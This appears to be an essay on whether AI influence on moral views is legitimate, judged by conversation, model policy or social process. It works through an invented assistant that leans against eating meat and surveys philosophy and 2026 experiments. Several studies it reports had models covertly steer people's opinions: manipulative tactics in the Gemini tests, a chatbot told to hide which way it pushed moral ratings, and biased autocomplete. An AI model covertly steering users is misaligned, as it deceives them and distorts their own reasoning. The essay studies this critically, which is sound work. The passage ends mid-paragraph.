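# Whether the Legitimacy of AI Influence Lies in Single Conversations or in Whole Social Processes

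## What exactly is being judged when we ask whether AI influence is legitimate?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer moral questions for many people. Philosophers and social scientists have begun to ask when these answers influence people's views legitimately, which is a separate question from whether the answers are accurate or harmful. Much of the difficulty comes from scale, because similar conversations with millions of people may shift a whole society's moral opinions even if nobody would object to any one of them. A judgement of legitimacy can apply to the conversation, the assistant or the shift in opinion, and the verdict may differ for each.

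An invented example will serve throughout. An assistant has 100 million users in one country, and they often ask it whether eating meat is wrong. It gives accurate, relevant reasons on both sides and answers users' objections. It never lies, flatters or nags, and it never states a view of its own. But it always gives the case against eating meat a little more room, such as one extra argument or a rejoinder that the other side doesn't get. A *lean* is a model's small, steady tendency to favour one side of a contested question. Ten years later, far more people in the country think that eating meat is wrong.

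The example deliberately leaves open whether someone at the company chose the lean or it came out of training unnoticed, and whether eating meat is wrong. How much of the movement a lean like this could cause is a question of evidence, so suppose for now that it caused a good part of it.

### Legitimacy, correctness and harm

In political philosophy, legitimacy is usually a property of power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision-making, identifies the field's central question as why some people may hold power over others in a society of free and equal people. Philosophers developed their answers mostly with the state in mind, and the paper finds that those answers fit automated systems badly. They fit the meat example even less well, since the assistant holds no office and gives no orders.

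A more fitting definition counts influence as legitimate when it changes someone's view in a way that gives them no justified complaint, whether or not the new view is correct. Being annoyed at losing an argument doesn't give a user a justified complaint. If an assistant tricks a user into a belief, she has a justified complaint even if she never finds out and is delighted with the belief.

Correctness is therefore a separate question. Suppose that eating meat really is wrong. The country has then moved towards the truth, but hypnosis or a well-placed lie could have moved it there too, and fair and open argument sometimes leads people into error. Researchers who want to measure AI influence also have a practical reason to keep the two questions apart, because they can't wait for agreement on abortion or taxes before they test a model. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx,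 2026) uses the deliberative poll as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions competing experts, talks in small groups and answers the same survey before and after. The researchers compared the opinion changes in four of these polls with the changes in 4,088 Americans who had discussed the same 65 policy proposals with one of six language models or, in a control group, had chatted about travel. People who disagree about the proposals can still agree that the poll is a fair way to change one's mind. However, the study compares only the direction and size of opinion changes, so a match is only indirect evidence about how the models changed people's opinions, and the researchers caution that the underlying mechanisms may differ.

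The strength of the arguments can bear on whether a user has a justified complaint. If the arguments against eating meat are in fact better, an assistant that gives them more room may simply be describing the debate accurately, and some would not call that a lean at all. But stronger arguments do not settle the matter, because a person can reach a true conclusion through influence she has every right to resent.

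Whether influence is harmful is likewise a separate question from whether it is legitimate. The country in the example may be no worse off for eating less meat, and it may well be healthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and that few if any philosophers think it wrong only because, and only when, it does harm. Legitimate influence can also do harm. Butchers in the example lose trade, but they would have lost it just as surely if novels and sermons had changed the country's mind, and losing a customer gives a butcher no grounds for calling the argument that persuaded her illegitimate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) stresses that reliance on AI advice need not be harmful and may widen access to expertise, and it calls on researchers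 to ask for whom, and against what baseline, such reliance improves or worsens outcomes. Even a complete answer would not settle whether anybody had been influenced in a way they could fairly object to.

### Four things one could judge

*A single reply.* Ana, one of the 100 million, asks the question after watching a documentary. She gets seven sound considerations, four against eating meat and three in its favour. Most people would find this reply acceptable. A vegetarian friend would probably have given her a more one-sided answer, and nobody would think worse of the friend for it. The reply also uses only means that Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls legitimate in its published account of how Claude should behave, such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments. If Ana thinks it over and changes her mind, a rater following the rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of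 real conversations with AI, would record genuine moral learning and no distortion of her values.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone might still manipulate a person (roughly, bypass or misuse their reasoning) with accurate information, by choosing what to include. Nutrition labels contain nothing false, for example, but they may draw a shopper's attention to health and away from taste. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression. But the extra argument in the answer Ana got is relevant to her question, and no answer can include everything, so the answer seems fine when judged alone.

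One candidate is a person's conversations over time. Over ten years, Ana asks the AI the question, or a related one about leather, fishing or what to feed the children, perhaps forty times. She begins to treat the amount of space each side gets in the answers as a measure of how strong its reasons are, and after a while she stops discussing the question with anyone else. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this *delegation*, by which they mean adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little independent checking or comparison with alternatives. Ben, another user, asks once and then argues about it with his brother-in-law for ten years.

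Ben has no grounds for complaint, but Ana may, although every reply she received was of the same kind as his. Whatever went wrong for her lies in the sequence of forty conversations, and someone who inspects them one by one may well find nothing wrong with any of them. *Who's in Charge?* has this limit, because its rules count a distortion only if the rater can trace it to the AI's influence within the interaction being rated. An *interaction-level test*, which judges what happens inside the exchanges, can cover a person's whole history with an assistant, but only if somebody keeps and reads that history. Evidence on long-term effects is also thin. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic study of how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves.

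A *model policy* is the way a model responds across everyone who raises a question. Anthropic's document suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because so many people write to it that its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". In the example, one reply that gives the case against meat an extra paragraph is almost no evidence of a lean, but if 100 million people get an extra paragraph on the same side, it can hardly be an accident of wording.

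An AI's answers can't be perfectly balanced, and defenders of nudges (small design choices that steer people without forcing them) make a similar point about doctors, who must state either a survival rate or a death rate, or put one first if they give both. They conclude that choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors still does wrong. By the same reasoning, a company isn't excused for a policy of tilting every reply one way just because each reply must tilt somehow. The analogy is strongest if the company chose the lean. If the lean came out of training and nobody noticed, the company is more like a passenger who keeps stumbling in the same direction, and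 it is less clear what a user could blame it for before someone points out the lean.

The policy can fail even when no single conversation does. It can also fail before it has changed anyone's mind, since a critic could already object to the lean in the first week. Companies do write down what they want at this level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents a formal framework for how the company's models should behave, which by OpenAI's own summary includes a guideline to avoid steering users with an agenda. But the model policy is the pattern in the replies, which may differ from the stated intention. The company in the example might publish a rule of strict even-handedness and release an assistant that falls slightly short of it. Anthropic's default that Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues wouldn't rule out the lean either, at least if applied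 literally, because the assistant in the example never states an opinion.

To judge the whole social process is to judge how people in a country came to change their views, including much that no conversation contains. Imagine two countries where the same assistant follows the same policy and gives identical replies. In the first, users know about the assistant's lean because journalists measured it years ago. Rival assistants lean other ways, schools hold debates on the subject, and farmers' groups and animal charities argue about it in public. In the second, nearly everyone asks the one assistant in private, nobody has measured its lean, and public debate has dwindled because people feel they have already had the argument. Many people would still say that views changed in a worse way in the second country. Adding more assistants might help less than one would hope. Hewitt and colleagues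 found no overall significant difference among their six models in how they shifted people's views, though a null result in one experiment is far from showing that the models influence people in the same way.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, distinguish *interactional* judgment of a social practice, which concerns wrongs done to individuals in particular dealings, from *structural* judgment, which concerns the social arrangements those dealings build up, including effects that are large at scale but slight for each person. They write about targeted advertising, newsfeeds and recommendation algorithms, so their analysis only partly fits a chat assistant that answers when asked, but one of their cases carries over well. A badge that nudges a shopper towards a particular Amazon product may well benefit that shopper, while each such purchase also helps to concentrate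 retail in one company. In politics, they argue, moving a group by a fraction of a percentage point can be decisive, and the outcome troubles them less than the fact that a few people have the means to produce it.

Others judge legitimacy by the part people play in their own change. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses systems whose predictions help to bring about what they predict, and calls the resulting change in a population's values illegitimate because the people concerned took no meaningful active part in it. The meat example is hard to classify under this standard. Each user took an active part in changing their own view by asking, reading, objecting and thinking. But nobody took part in deciding that the country as a whole should drift, and under the second country's conditions nobody could have seen that it was drifting.

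The word "legitimate" is hard to apply at this level. The definition above refers to someone's justified complaint, but Benn and Lazar hold that individuals, simply as individuals, have no claim to one cumulative outcome over another, and that a society has to decide such things together. So if the process went wrong in the second country, it isn't obvious who has a complaint. Each citizen might have one, or only all of them jointly, and a sceptic will suspect that nobody does.

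### The rival answers

One answer is that only acts of influence can be judged legitimate or illegitimate. If no user has a justified complaint about how their own view changed, then the country has no justified complaint either. Anyone who calls the process illegitimate is either confused or indirectly referring to bad conversations that no one has identified yet. An act can include one person's long series of exchanges, so Ana's case does not count against this answer.

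Another view is that the model policy is the right thing to judge. The developer can actually change the policy, every reply comes from it, and examining it can reveal a lean that no one could detect by reading single conversations.

On a third view, the social process matters in its own right. A society's views can change in an objectionable way even when each conversation and the policy behind them are acceptable, because legitimacy also depends on the conditions under which people talk, such as whether they encounter rival views at all.

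The remaining answer is that acts and processes both matter and neither can be reduced to the other. A tricked user has a complaint even if public debate in their country is flourishing, and a country may have a complaint even if nobody in it was tricked. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what to do when judgments of the act and the process conflict, as they seem to in the second country, where Ben's conversation was perfectly good.

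## What do tests of a single conversation look for, and what do they miss?

When we call Ben's conversation perfectly good, we assume that we can tell good conversations from bad ones. Most people would start by asking whether the assistant had manipulated him. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their main accounts lead to different verdicts on the assistant in the meat example.

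### What makes influence manipulative

One test counts influence as manipulation only if it bypasses the target's reasoning altogether. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, and so would hypnosis. Ana's case doesn't meet the test, because she reads seven considerations, raises objections and thinks the answers over. But very little influence does meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would excuse guilt trips and emotional blackmail, since the victims still deliberate. If we relax the test so that any non-rational influence counts, it covers too much. A candidate who dresses up for an interview influences the interviewer without giving any real evidence of what she is like day to day, and few people would call that manipulation.

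The lean is hard to classify under the relaxed standard. Each argument Ana reads is a reason, but the amount of space each side gets is not. If she reads four arguments against eating meat and three for it, and is left with a vague sense that the case against is stronger, the number of arguments has influenced her as well as their content. Yet it is not unreasonable for her to consider the number, because when a well-informed friend can think of more to say for one side, that is some evidence about the two sides.

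Several philosophers therefore ask whether an influence makes deliberation worse, even if it doesn't bypass deliberation. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. The assistant passes this test if nobody meant it to lean. It fails if the company chose the lean hoping that users would overrate the case against meat.

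Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. The assistant tells Ana nothing false and doesn't try to disgust her, but it may draw too much of her attention to one side. Whether it does depends on how much attention the arguments deserve.

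Noggle's early version and a similar account by Claudia Mills go by what the influencer regards as faulty. By that standard, a sincere fanatic who persuades people with terrible arguments he believes is not manipulating them, and neither is the assistant, unless someone at the company thought the extra argument undeserved. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, but then a rater has to know how strong the case against meat is before she can say whether one extra argument is too many. People who disagree about meat would end up disagreeing about whether Ana had been manipulated, which is what separating legitimacy from correctness was meant to avoid.

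The assistant does best on a test that defines manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced it is the best course. Ana's assistant doesn't sulk or nag, and she loses nothing by disagreeing with it. But most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, so the assistant could pass this test and still manipulate her in another way.

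Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits methods that exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as framing effects and cognitive biases, because people seldom notice these methods. It doesn't fit nagging well, because people almost always notice it.

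The assistant does worst on this account. Ana can see everything in the reply and count the arguments herself, but she can't see that the count favors the same side every time and for everybody. To find out, she would have to ask the question repeatedly or compare answers with strangers. So the influence is arguably hidden, at least in a country where nobody has measured the lean. In a country where journalists measured it years ago and users know about it, the same reply would pass. A defender can answer that the test depends on what Ana knows, which is a fact about her. But if she knows about the lean, it is because of the newspapers, and a rater who has only the transcript can't tell which country she lives in. The definition may also be too broad, since the order of chapters in a textbook shapes what students think is important and hardly any of them notice.

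Michael Klenk thinks manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude. On his account, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows people reasons to think or do what he wants. A salesman who uses sound arguments only because they sell, and would just as readily use unsound ones, would seem to qualify. With a chat assistant, the attitude that matters is presumably the company's. If the company trained its model to set out the best reasons on each side, tested it for biases and missed a small one, then it took care, and the assistant passes Klenk's test. If it instead trained the model to produce whatever answers users rated highly, and the case against meat happened to be popular, then nobody cared whether the extra argument showed users any reasons, and the assistant probably fails.

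That last possibility is one case of a general problem with machines. An algorithm that tries many designs and keeps the ones that work may settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intention, and others that machines manipulate only in a loose sense. One can also trace the fault to careless designers, which seems the most natural way to apply Klenk's account to a lean that nobody chose.

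Given so much disagreement, some philosophers doubt that defining manipulation is possible or necessary. Shlomo Cohen argues that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and innocent influence. If so, the assistant might be manipulative to a very small degree. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In the meat example, that feature is selective emphasis.

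### Whether one conversation can show the lean

A single reply is almost no evidence that a model leans toward one side. The extra argument Ana got could also be due to chance or the way she phrased her question, or it could fairly reflect a debate in which one side has more arguments.

A single reply is weak evidence of a lean. Suppose that a balanced assistant gives the extra argument to each side half the time, while the leaning assistant always gives it to the case against meat. The leaning assistant is then only twice as likely as the balanced one to give a reply like Ana's. It is 1,024 times as likely to give ten such replies in a row, so Ana could have detected the lean from her forty conversations if she had kept them and counted. But she would not have detected a subtler assistant that favoured the case against meat 55 per cent of the time. Telling 55 per cent from 50 takes about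 780 replies, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean and the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and hardly any user has asked one question that often.

Still, a conversation can contain a fault that can't be detected from that conversation alone. Someone who loses money on a loaded die has a legitimate complaint, even though one throw can't show that the die is loaded. Defenders of interaction-level tests can therefore argue that the wrong happens inside the conversation and only the evidence for it lies elsewhere. This seems right if the company made the assistant lean one way on purpose. It is less convincing if nobody chose the lean, because we know how often a fair die should land on six, but nobody can say how many arguments on each side Ana was owed.

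### Wronging people with good reasons

Some philosophers now argue that rational persuasion can be wrong. Writers on manipulation usually treat it as the innocent alternative, on the grounds that someone who only gives you reasons leaves you free to make up your own mind. The philosophers who disagree define rational persuasion strictly, so that nobody can object that their cases are really manipulation. You rationally persuade someone if you bring them to adopt an attitude only by giving them reasons for it, they adopt it because they recognise those reasons, and you intend all of this. A reason here is a fact that counts in favour of the attitude, and you must state it openly. Lies, threats, bribes and subliminal images don't qualify.

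When coercion, deception and manipulation are wrong, it may be because they interfere with people's capacity to decide for themselves, lead them into mistakes, treat them as less than equals or harm them. Sometimes the influencer lacks the standing to influence anyone in that way, like a stranger who weighs in on a married couple's argument. According to this argument, someone can influence others in any of these ways while giving only good reasons. Each feature makes an act wrong only *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against the act but can be outweighed.

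Suppose a politician visits a town hit hard by recession and explains her plans to create jobs. The plans are real, and the voters have good reason to want them. She doesn't mention her support for gay rights, which many of them would dislike, though she talks about it readily elsewhere. Everything she says there is true and relevant, and a voter who supports her does so for reasons he understands. He may still be mistaken about what he is voting for, and she may have treated him mainly as a vote to collect.

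The argument gives interaction-level tests more to check than whether a reply's reasons are all true and relevant. A rater can also ask whether the selection of reasons misled Ana about how the arguments compare. If the company chose the lean to make users overrate one side, that is probably enough to condemn it. If nobody chose the lean, the strict definition doesn't apply, because nobody was trying to persuade Ana of anything. But the company may still be at fault, because leading people into mistakes through carelessness can be wrong too.

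The argument is much less help to a rater who has only a transcript. A voter can't tell from the politician's speech what she left out; he needs to know what she tells other audiences. Standing depends on facts even further from the conversation. Nobody minds when Ana's vegetarian friend makes a one-sided case, but whether a company is entitled to tilt the answers that 100 million people receive depends on its position in the country, including how many rivals it has and whether anyone can answer back. So the argument strengthens the moral case against the lean, but it also makes it clearer that the relevant facts are outside the transcript.

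### Testing for manipulation in an experiment

Researchers have started to look for faults of this kind in large numbers of conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, in which a team at Google DeepMind tested one of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, for instance on a policy or on how to split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards with arguments on them. Everyone then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

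The model's hidden goal was to move the person towards a particular view. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with one group. With another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They then used a second AI system, which they had checked against human ratings, to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency.

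The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the researchers had told it to, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. On policy, it was more effective than the cards by three of the four measures of changed beliefs and behaviour. But the researchers found no significant difference in effectiveness between the model told to manipulate and the one that wasn't, even though the first used the tactics more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and maligning others with more, though these are only correlations.

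The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume results from one subject or country will hold in another, and that they need to measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how often those tactics work.

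The policy result suggests that a model can change people's minds about as well without the listed tactics as with them. Some of that change may have come from good arguments. But selective emphasis isn't among the eight tactics, so a judge using the list would find nothing wrong with any of the assistant's replies in the meat example. The comparison with the cards wouldn't reveal the slant either, because the cards were also one-sided. It measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, not the effect of the slant itself.

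The researchers recognise part of this problem. They chose small stakes partly because minor harm to individuals may add up to serious harm across a society, and they acknowledge that testing one person's conversation with one model "only partially addresses" the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

### Testing for distorted values in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion, in which a user forms false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, they mostly rated the potential for distortion.

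Severe potential for distortion was rare. It was most common for beliefs about reality, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 per cent.

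They found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they warn against reading much into this because their method depends on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. That is a serious limitation for questions like the one about meat, since the more thoroughly an assistant changes a person's values, the less reason that person has to regret it. User satisfaction is no better as a guide. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

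The classifier distinguishes distorted values from genuine moral learning by whether the assistant or the user does the judging. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the assistant helps a user clarify her own values or offers several perspectives, and she works towards her own position. The instructions also exempt educational settings and "genuine exploration with integration", and they count it as a good sign when a user pushes back. In an example at the next level, a user asks whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant tells him flatly that it was disrespectful and immature. At the severe end, users ask dozens of times whether they are good people, or say that they trust the assistant's judgment more than their own.

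This approach ignores which conclusion the user reaches, which is an advantage because people who disagree about meat could apply it and get the same answer. But it is bad at detecting a lean. An assistant that once told Ana bluntly that eating meat is wrong would probably get a worse rating than one that presented both sides with a slight tilt for ten years. This is partly reasonable, because a blunt opinion is easy to recognise and argue with. But the classifier doesn't measure whether the perspectives offered were fairly balanced, so Ana could work carefully towards her own position using slightly tilted materials without lowering the rating.

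The boundary between the lowest two levels also matters because ordinary moral discussion starts to become influence there. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. On a four-level scale, that standard treats two ratings as agreeing even when one rater sees no potential for distortion and the other sees mild potential.

### Why one might still judge only conversations

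It is still worth judging conversations one at a time, because people can check a transcript. Two raters who disagree about eating meat can read the same reply and agree that it contains a lie or a guilt trip, and the developer can then try to train the fault out of the model. Nobody has a comparable record of how opinion changed across a country. Tests of single conversations can also reveal problems for a whole society. At the rates in *Who's in Charge?*, which came from looking for bad conversations, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs.

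Each of those conversations also involves an identifiable person. Some users in the study sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users can say what happened to them and what they want put right, whereas nobody is so obviously placed to complain when a country's opinions drift.

Perhaps the best reason for judging only single conversations is that it leaves people free to be persuaded. Suppose that Ben gives up meat after his one conversation and ten years of arguing with his brother-in-law. If we call the country's change of view illegitimate, we seem to be telling him that a conviction he reached by weighing reasons is suspect. Moral campaigns have always depended on persuading people, often one at a time. Anyone who preferred the old opinion could use a rule against the combined effect of many fair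 persuasions to condemn any campaign that succeeded.

The main objection is that the test loses some of these advantages when it is applied to the lean. If a rater goes only by the transcript, her judgment is easy to check, but she will find nothing wrong with the assistant. If she also considers what the company knew or whether the public had heard about the lean, she may be able to condemn it, but she is no longer judging the conversation by what happens inside it. Defenders can reasonably accept the first option. People put up with an extra argument from friends, teachers and newspapers all the time, and if it makes almost no difference to any one person, it is hard to see whom it wrongs. That reply depends on how much difference a conversation makes.

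## How far can an acceptable conversation move someone's moral views?

Several teams published experiments in 2026 on how far an exchange with an AI system moves people's views. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they gave their models different jobs. Some told the model to move people in a particular direction, which is *directed persuasion*. Others gave no such instruction, or even told the model not to take a side, and people's views shifted anyway, perhaps because of an *unintended lean*. Only this second kind of experiment clearly resembles the meat example, where the assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone and perhaps nobody at the company knows about the lean. The experiments on directed persuasion are still useful because they show how far a polite, reasonable conversation can move a person and whether someone reading it afterwards would notice anything wrong.

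### Persuasion with a hidden direction

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about moral views, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight everyday scenes, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Participants rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. The chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, discussed the scene in four of the eight rounds and made small talk in the other four, for example about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

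When it discussed a scene, the chatbot secretly tried to lower the participant's first rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. To lower a rating, it brought up things like the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure he was under. To raise one, it brought up foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's job. For example, it would make excuses for the teacher to a participant who had condemned him.

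Participants moved in both directions. Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and averaged 6.8 when 47 of the participants rated the scenes again 14 to 16 days later. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to that average. Ratings from the small-talk rounds stayed much the same. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed less, and less consistently.

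The effect may have lasted, as Teng and colleagues conclude, but the evidence for their claim that it even grew is weak, since ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. People who give an unusually high rating one day also tend to give a more ordinary one later, whatever happens in between. By the follow-up, high ratings from the small-talk rounds had fallen too, so for harsh judgments the gap between the two sets of scenes had narrowed. The small talk is also a poor comparison because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and five more minutes of thinking about a scene might do the same without any pushing.

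The evidence that participants didn't notice the influence is also indirect. The researchers infer it from the fact that participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it just as much.

A rater who saw only the transcripts would probably pass most of these conversations. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, restate the participant's reasons before adding its own, admit uncertainty and end each turn with a question. The classifier in *Who's in Charge?* would probably give many of these exchanges its best rating. A rater who also saw the instructions would have to reconsider, because the researchers told the chatbot to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. If manipulation is hidden influence, the chatbot was designed to manipulate people.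 The chatbot also does badly on Michael Klenk's account, because a number on a scale determined which reasons each participant heard.

One could defend the chatbot because its instructions also asked it to make each rating "more justified and more reflective". People with strong opinions often benefit from hearing the other side, and a good teacher might well argue against whatever a student says first. But if the student asks what he is trying to do, she can expect an honest answer.

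Influence can be even harder to spot when the AI makes no argument. In two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 participants wrote about contested issues while an AI system, which the researchers had set up to favour one side, offered to finish their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

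A survey after the task found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence. The suggestions also had more effect than similar text that participants only read. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. That figure is second-hand and the sample came from online panels, so both need some caution. The survey also measured attitudes only soon after writing.

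Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports one explanation from the researchers, that users end up writing the biased view themselves and people tend to come to believe what they have written. This explanation is incomplete if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their views.

Little in a single interaction would fail an interaction-level test here. Half a sentence about the death penalty is not a lie, a threat or a guilt trip, and the user is free to type something else. The assistant would still count as manipulative under many accounts of manipulation, if they apply to it, because it changes people's attitudes without giving them much reason to change. A rater would probably have to read every suggestion from a writing session to see that they all favoured the same side. This bias is easier to detect than the one in the meat example, because the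 assistant makes many suggestions in one sitting and the researchers deliberately made it strong.

Some participants learned about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but the warnings did not help, and their attitudes still shifted. The meat assistant's lean is no longer hidden in the country where journalists have measured it, but if a warning doesn't reduce the influence, users there may move just as far as users in the other country. In that case, they have perhaps consented to the influence without being any better protected from it.

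Warnings have worked better in other experiments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. It persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data were skewed towards the opposing party's sources. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people doing a classification task were less likely to adopt an AI's systematic mistakes if they had been warned it could be wrong. In one of the three experiments, however, the warning did not stop them from following bad suggestions while the AI was still helping.

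The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. A warning may work when it gives people a reason to distrust the particular source, such as that it sides with their opponents, and do little when people learn only that the source is biased. If so, telling the public about the assistant's lean would protect the country's meat eaters more than voters who are undecided on the question, because undecided voters have no side for the assistant to oppose.

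### When nobody chooses the direction

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, come closer to the meat example, because they tried to stop their models from persuading anyone. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Another, aged 23, paid half the household rent and cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but had just signed a lease two hours away.

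Each participant advised on three dilemmas. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with an AI system (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash), while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models' instructions named no values and ruled out advocating for any. Each model was to act as a thinking partner to participants, "never telling them what to recommend".

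After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled people who care about various things. The researchers combined the answers into one score, which is higher the more weight someone gives to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. Compared with the people who read the summary, those who had talked to an AI moved towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another). The movement was similar for all three models and came mainly from higher scores on self-enhancement. Participants did not report caring much less about others.

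The shift had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues compare the shift to a compass needle that swings near a magnet and then swings back.

It is difficult to name an interaction-level test that these conversations would fail. The models didn't recommend anything, so a rater would find no verdict to object to, and the participants wrote their own advice. Nobody intended to move participants' views in a particular direction, so accounts of manipulation that require such an aim don't apply. Participants thought well of all three systems, and their opinions of the systems did not predict how far their views moved. The influence was hidden, but apparently from everyone, including the people who wrote the instructions.

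It is less clear whether the models' own leanings caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect that they did, because other researchers have found that commercial models tend to reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations. But talking to the AI took a median of about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time may have mattered. The experiment also had no human thinking partners for comparison. If talking through someone's dilemma with a sensible friend also makes people think more about that person's own interests, the AI systems may have had only the effect that any such conversation has. An adviser who has been talking about a 23-year-old with a signed lease might reasonably end up more concerned about what the 23-year-old wants.

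These results seem to conflict with those from Hong Kong, where changes lasted two weeks, but the two teams measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same scenes each time, while Rahman's team gave participants a new dilemma and new questions. Someone can remember her verdict on the teacher and his ruler without having become more lenient in general. The Hong Kong paper's title refers to lasting changes in moral values, but its evidence is of lasting changes in verdicts on particular cases.

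A short-lived shift can still matter if it comes when someone is making a decision. Suppose Ana asks the assistant about meat while planning the food for a wedding. An influence that lasts half an hour may be enough to decide the menu, and it can happen again the next time she asks.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested something even closer to the extra argument in Ana's answers. Their 1,912 participants, who resembled the US population on several measures, read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers had prompted the model to write one set as a historian and teacher with no political slant,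 one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

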